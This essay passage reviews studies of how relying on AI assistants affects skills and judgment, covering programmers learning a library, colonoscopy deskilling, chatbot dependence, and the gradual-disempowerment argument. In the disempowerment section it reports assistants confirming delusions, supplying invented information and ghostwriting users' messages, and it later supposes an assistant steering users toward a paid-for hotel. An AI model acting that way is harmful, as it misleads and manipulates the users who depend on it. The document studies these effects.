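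Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied adults learning something new for work. They had 52 programmers complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half had access to a GPT-4o assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The AI group didn't finish reliably faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions, but all of its members finished the second task in time, while four of the 26 people without AI did not.

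The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six patterns.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
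| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Got the code, then asked about it until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The scores are rough because each pattern had only two to seven people, and programmers who ask about concepts may learn more whatever tools they have. Still, asking about concepts took only two and a half minutes longer than handing over everything, which looks worthwhile for someone who will use the library again next week.

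The largest gap between the AI group and the control group was in debugging, or finding and fixing errors in code. People without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, notes that people will still need such skills to catch AI's mistakes. A programmer who can't debug has less to gain from checking the assistant's code, and if she checks less, she gets even less practice. This cycle is plausible, but observing it would take months, and the experiment lasted about an hour.

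Other studies find that people learn nothing from the help, which is different from losing a skill. Shen and Tamkin cite research in which AI improved people's work on tasks such as performance reviews, but the improvement disappeared when they next worked alone. In another study they cite, consultants without technical training could do data analysis with AI but not after it was taken away. The researchers compared AI to an exoskeleton, a powered frame that makes its wearer stronger only while it is on.

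### Doctors who had the skill already

Students and new users of a library haven't yet learned what they are being tested on. To find out whether AI erodes an established skill, researchers have studied colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI systems can now mark suspicious growths on the screen as the doctor looks.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, some before their clinics introduced it and some after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. If AI caused the fall, doctors' use of it in some colonoscopies led to worse care in those they performed without it.

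However, the study wasn't randomized, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have been falling anyway. The review found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of procedures in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

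| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers accounted for differences between patients, neither group was reliably better or worse afterwards than before they had it. Three of the experienced doctors found more than they had at the start, and three found less.

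Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference from the Polish results. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. A habit of waiting for the software to mark something might fade once the software is gone. The experienced Norwegians also may never have relied on the AI. It didn't raise their detection rate, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing.

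The two studies also contradict each other less than they seem to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the data are consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase (one did only 14), so a modest change in their skill could also have gone unnoticed.

Limited evidence suggests that AI may also improve skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with AI performed better later, though the study used existing records and covered only six doctors. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study in which doctors' unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced, and the best of them improved faster. However, doctors tend to improve over three years with or without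 AI.

The colonoscopy results may underestimate how much skill and judgment people lose when they hand over a whole task. A doctor whose AI draws a box around a growth still sees the whole image and has to decide whether the box is right, but a traveler whose assistant sends her three hotels doesn't see the several hundred others.

### When the assistant goes away

An outage or a ban could serve as a natural experiment, because it takes an assistant away from everybody at once, including people who would never volunteer for a study. Nobody seems to have published a study that uses a chatbot outage to measure skill. Even a good one would be hard to interpret, because people might do badly without having lost any skill, just as office workers do badly in a power cut mainly because they had planned their day around electricity.

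The closest evidence comes from experiments that asked people to work without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the programmers who had agreed to do so used AI anyway. In the second, which gave stricter warnings, about 25% did. These programmers were paid and may only have wanted to finish quickly. But other developers turned down paid work with METR because they might have had to do it without AI. Together, these cases suggest that many people will go to some trouble to avoid working without AI, whether or not they are still able to.

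Zheng and colleagues noticed that students who had got poor results from ChatGPT on one quiz problem often used it the same way on the next, so experience alone didn't teach them to use it well. If people repeat habits that give poor results, they are unlikely to abandon one that only means they get less practice.

### Emotional and habitual need

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab directly studied people's need for a chatbot in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use a text or voice version of ChatGPT for four weeks and to have different kinds of conversation with it. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms a person's wellbeing.

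People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But they largely chose how much to use it, so random assignment doesn't show that heavy use caused these differences. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The researchers caution that heavy use can't explain the outcomes on its own. In a firmer test, researchers would ask a random half of heavy users to cut down and then see whether they became less lonely.

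For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the most dependent users consulted it before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first, and worried about running into message limits. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of dependence, the user seemed to have no effective support from other people. Losing the assistant could be worse for these users than depending on it.

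### Handing over judgment

Sharma and colleagues focused mainly on disempowerment. In their sense, a conversation disempowers someone if it leaves her with false beliefs, with value judgments that aren't really hers, or acting against her own values. They looked for conversations that could do this. For example, an assistant might confirm a delusion, tell a user who is right in a quarrel, or write every message she sends to a man she is dating and tell her how many hours to wait before replying.

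Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and fewer than 1% of those about software.

These rates are per conversation, not per person. With 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would come to about 76,000 a day. If severe cases were spread evenly, someone who had 500 conversations a year would have roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one that year. The cases are more likely to be concentrated among a small number of users who have them repeatedly, but Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation in isolation, so they can't tell whether that is true.

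A conversation with the potential for harm doesn't necessarily cause it. A patient who follows her doctor's advice also hands over judgment, usually for good reason. Signs of actual harm were less common. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they appeared to have acted in ways that didn't fit their values. Many in the second group regretted sending a message the AI had written, and some said it hadn't sounded like them. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice don't always tell the chatbot.

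Users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations that could disempower them. Ratings fell well below average only when users showed signs of regretting an action or a judgment. People who had come to believe something false still rated the conversation highly, perhaps because they didn't know it was false.

In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. Users may have come to trust Claude with more personal matters, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The classifier adds uncertainty too. Its ratings were within one level of human judges' ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

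### Many small delegations

So far the harm, if there is any, falls on the person who delegates. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that many convenient delegations could add up to a loss of control for humanity as a whole, without any AI system seizing power. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
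2. As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at more kinds of work, including making decisions, organizations that insist on human control lose out to those that don't.
3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them. A strike achieves little if AI can do the strikers' jobs, and a state that lives on taxes from AI companies depends less on its citizens' goodwill.
4. Losses in one area spread to others. Companies that grow rich through AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which might otherwise have restrained them.
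5. Eventually people can no longer command resources or change outcomes, and perhaps can't meet their basic needs.

Delegating a choice can make sense for each person and still leave everyone worse off. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 travelers visit a city every year, and letting an agent choose the hotel saves each of them $40 worth of time. But every traveler who compares hotels carefully gives hotel owners a little more reason to keep rooms quiet and prices fair, which is worth 5 cents to each of the 1,000. A traveler who delegates gains $40 and loses 5 cents, so she is better off. If all of them delegate, each gains $40 but loses $50 (1,000 × $0.05), a net loss of $10.

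Making each assistant more faithful to its user might not fix this, since the travelers' agents may have done exactly what they were asked to do. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems isn't enough, and they admit that nobody has a concrete plan likely to work.

Liu and colleagues present their experiments as evidence for this hypothesis at the level of individual thinking. The connection is loose because Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require anyone to lose a skill. A government could stop needing its taxpayers even if they were all still excellent at math. Skills matter more for regaining control, since people who can no longer judge an AI system's work will find it harder to take decisions back from it, even if they keep the legal right to do so. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people and companies to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to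 replace, which could weaken human abilities before the AI is good enough to take over.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out human resistance. In his reading, every feedback loop in them makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas history contains plenty of it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

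Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not manage to notice and organize, because the same pressures would be weakening the institutions they would organize through. Recent events give Jedlička some support. States have sued OpenAI, a court has limited how Google can buy defaults, and legislators have regulated companion chatbots. But these measures target particular harms or unfair contracts. None limits how much people or companies delegate, and it is hard to imagine a popular law that would make travelers choose their own hotels. Jedlička also expects the fear of advanced AI to provoke social conflict and sudden changes of course, possibly before the technology arrives.

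### The comparison with calculators and GPS

People have given up skills to machines before and seldom regret it. Few adults do long division, and most drivers would struggle to cross an unfamiliar city with a paper map. Sharma and colleagues give the example of losing the ability to navigate by the stars while gaining GPS. They don't count this as disempowerment, because a person with GPS can still see her situation accurately and go where she wants.

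In simple terms, giving up a skill is worthwhile if

value of the time saved > chance of needing the skill × loss from not having it

Suppose GPS saves the traveler ten hours a year, worth $360. Twice a year her phone dies, and she takes a $30 taxi because she can't read a map. After paying for the taxis she is still $300 better off, so she can let her map-reading skill fade. The same calculation gives a different result for a doctor who occasionally has to work without AI, because a growth she misses could become a cancer.

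The sum also assumes that the traveler knows when she needs the skill. She will notice a dead phone or a wrong turn that ends at a river. But if her assistant recommends a poor hotel because the owner paid, she may need her old skill at comparing hotels to discover that something is wrong. A calculator doesn't raise this problem, because its answers are almost always right and no advertiser gains from changing them.

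Kulveit and colleagues add that the calculator took over arithmetic but left people to decide what to calculate and why. AI can increasingly make those decisions too, so people may not be able to move on to more demanding work as they did before. This shift is still incomplete, since the traveler decides for herself that she wants to go to Lisbon.

Another reason calculators did little harm to people's skills is how people chose to use them. Schools kept teaching arithmetic by hand, and Liu and colleagues note that a child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra. Adults could protect a skill similarly. The traveler could choose one hotel a year herself before looking at the assistant's suggestion. This would take one evening and give her an occasional check on the assistant's advice, but nobody has tested whether such infrequent practice is enough to maintain the skill.
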